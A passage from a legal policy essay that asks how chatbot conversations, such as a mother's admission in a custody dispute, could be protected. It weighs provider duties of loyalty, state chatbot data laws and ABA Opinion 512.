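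Erickson bases the duty on how companies design conversational agents. A company that makes its product seem like an attentive adviser invites the trust people give advisers, and should accept the responsibilities that come with that trust. An agent that met this standard could ask users about their privacy preferences at the start of a conversation and offer chats that disappear after a set time. It would disclose conflicts of interest, for example by telling someone who asks about business loans that payday lenders fund the platform.

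In the custody case, a loyal provider could not sell the mother's conversation or use it against her interests. It should also warn her, before she confides in it, that a court may order disclosure. If it received a subpoena, it should tell her and object to any excessive demand.

But a duty of loyalty would not keep the conversation out of court, because the father's lawyer could still demand the chat from the mother herself. Erickson writes that information given to a fiduciary is privileged, which is true of lawyers but not of fiduciaries in general. Investment advisers, for example, can owe their clients fiduciary duties, but those clients usually have no privilege.

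Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection in 2019. They argued that directors of American companies owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and that a company that earns its money by exploiting users' data can't easily be loyal to the users as well. Balkin answered that directors have no duty to break the law for profit. If a statute required the company to be loyal to its users, directors would have to comply, as they already do with safety and employment laws.

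Balkin's answer deals with the legal conflict but not the incentive. Erickson acknowledges that loyalty may reduce engagement, but hopes companies will gain longer-term trust in return. A company under pressure to grow will probably read a vague duty as narrowly as it can. Doctors in the United States likewise have a duty to their patients but can profit from unnecessary tests, so the law also bans specific conduct. For example, it generally stops doctors from referring Medicare patients for certain services to businesses in which they have a financial interest.

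### Limits on retention, sale, advertising and training

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Early laws dealt mainly with telling users they were talking to a machine and responding to suicidal users, but more of the recent bills limit what companies can do with conversations.

Utah was early to impose a duty on providers. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) bars suppliers of mental-health chatbots from selling users' messages or sharing them with third parties. A supplier can share the health information a contractor needs to make the chatbot work, but both must then follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules as if the supplier were a healthcare provider.

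*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a broader model for legislators that covers all chatbots. In July, two House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, introduced a federal bill based on it (MLex, *US House Democrats Foushee, Casar introduce 'People-First Chatbot Act'*, 2026). New Jersey's version, A5607, passed its first committee on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and was before the Appropriations Committee in mid-November (Giella, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, 2026).

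| | Utah's law | People-First model bill | New Jersey's A5607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Mental health only | All | All |
| Retention | No limit | Five years, with exceptions | Generally two years |
| Sale of chats | Banned, as is most sharing | Banned | Banned |
| Advertising | No use of messages to choose or tailor ads, except to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself | No use of chats to choose or tailor ads | Restricted |
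| Training | No specific limit | Adults must consent; banned for minors | Restricted |
| Enforcement | State fines of up to $2,500 per violation | Regulators and users' lawsuits | Penalties of $5,000 per violation; users can sue for damages |

Utah's law may not cover the mother's chatbot. It applies only if the supplier presents the product as able to provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. A general-purpose assistant might meet the second test, but its provider would probably dispute that. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules to exempt some of their key products.

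None of these rules clearly stops the father's lawyer from getting the mother's chats. Utah's law doesn't mention subpoenas, and courts are reluctant to recognize a privilege that a legislature has not expressly created. The model bill would require government bodies, but not private litigants like the father, to get a wiretap warrant before compelling a provider to hand over chats. It would also give users the right to download their conversations in a readable format, which is useful to the mother but would make it harder for her to tell the court that she can't produce them.

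Retention limits could protect her older chats by deleting them before anyone can demand them. Automatic deletion is especially useful to people who don't think about deleting chats until a dispute begins, when they may have to preserve everything relevant. But five years is a very long limit, and even a two-year limit would keep chats from much of a failing marriage. The conversation about cocaine was during the dispute, so she would have to keep it under any of these rules.

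A ban on sale protects her where court rules can't, because a chat bought by a data broker might reach an insurer or employer who would never have had grounds for a subpoena. In June 2026 members of Congress proposed banning the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*).

### Duties on the professionals who choose the tools

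If the mother instead tells her lawyer about the cocaine, and the lawyer enters what she said into an AI tool to draft a statement, the lawyer's professional duties apply. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, a lawyer must assess how likely the tool is to disclose a client's information, or give others access to it, before entering that information. The association tells lawyers to read the tool's terms and privacy policy, or to consult someone who has.

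A tool that learns from what lawyers enter might also repeat the mother's admission within the firm, to a colleague working on another client's case. The opinion requires the client's informed consent for such a tool, so the lawyer has to explain why she wants to use it, what information it will receive, and how others might use that information against the client.

The opinion is advisory, and each state applies its own rules. But it is easier to enforce than a duty on providers would be, because states already license lawyers and can discipline them. Its main weakness is that it covers only the lawyer's use of AI, and the mother may have typed her question a week before she met a lawyer.

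A lawyer can reduce this gap by asking about chatbots at the first meeting and giving the client a secure tool to use at the lawyer's direction. That would strengthen a claim to privilege even under *Heppner*, which left this situation open. Clinics can similarly offer patients a chatbot under a HIPAA contract.

### Which proposals fit together

In the mother's case, each proposal protects a different part of the conversation.

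| Proposal | What it would protect | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| HB 2410 | Probably her legal question; perhaps her fear of relapse | Everything to the provider, including for training and sale |
| Swire's privilege | Advice from a service announced as a lawyer or doctor | Anything she told an ordinary chatbot |
| Existing privilege, as Roth and Wexler read it | Preparation she needed in order to get help from her lawyer | Anything else, and all of it if she has no lawyer |
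| Work-product protection | Her legal question and the answer | Her fear of relapse and anything from before the dispute |
| Duty of loyalty | The chat against sale and other disloyal uses | The chat in court |
| Data statutes | The chat against sale and advertising; old chats after the limit | The recent chat in court |
| Opinion 512 | What her lawyer puts into an AI tool | What she types herself |

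The data statutes and the duty of loyalty complement each other because the statutes' specific bans give regulators something definite to enforce, while the general duty covers uses that legislators didn't foresee. States could adopt both now, without waiting for the privilege debate to be settled, and both would help the many users who never go to court.

A privilege should not come without duties on the provider, or the company could go on using conversations that a judge can't see. Adding a privilege would also require changing the model bill, which forbids providers from telling users that their chats are confidential. That ban makes sense while the claim would usually be misleading. But the studies of therapy patients suggest that people have to know about legal protection before it can affect what they disclose, so a provider with a real duty would need to be able to explain it.

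For the mother, the best addition would be a limited protection for people who seek legal or health advice from services whose providers can't use the conversation for anything else. Because it would cover health advice, it could protect what she said about her fear of relapse, which work-product protection probably would not. The father could ask a judge to read the conversation privately and release any part that showed a present danger to the child. This exception would give up some of the certainty that the Supreme Court valued in *Jaffee*, but the mother would still have more protection than she has now. The father could still question her or ask for a drug test.
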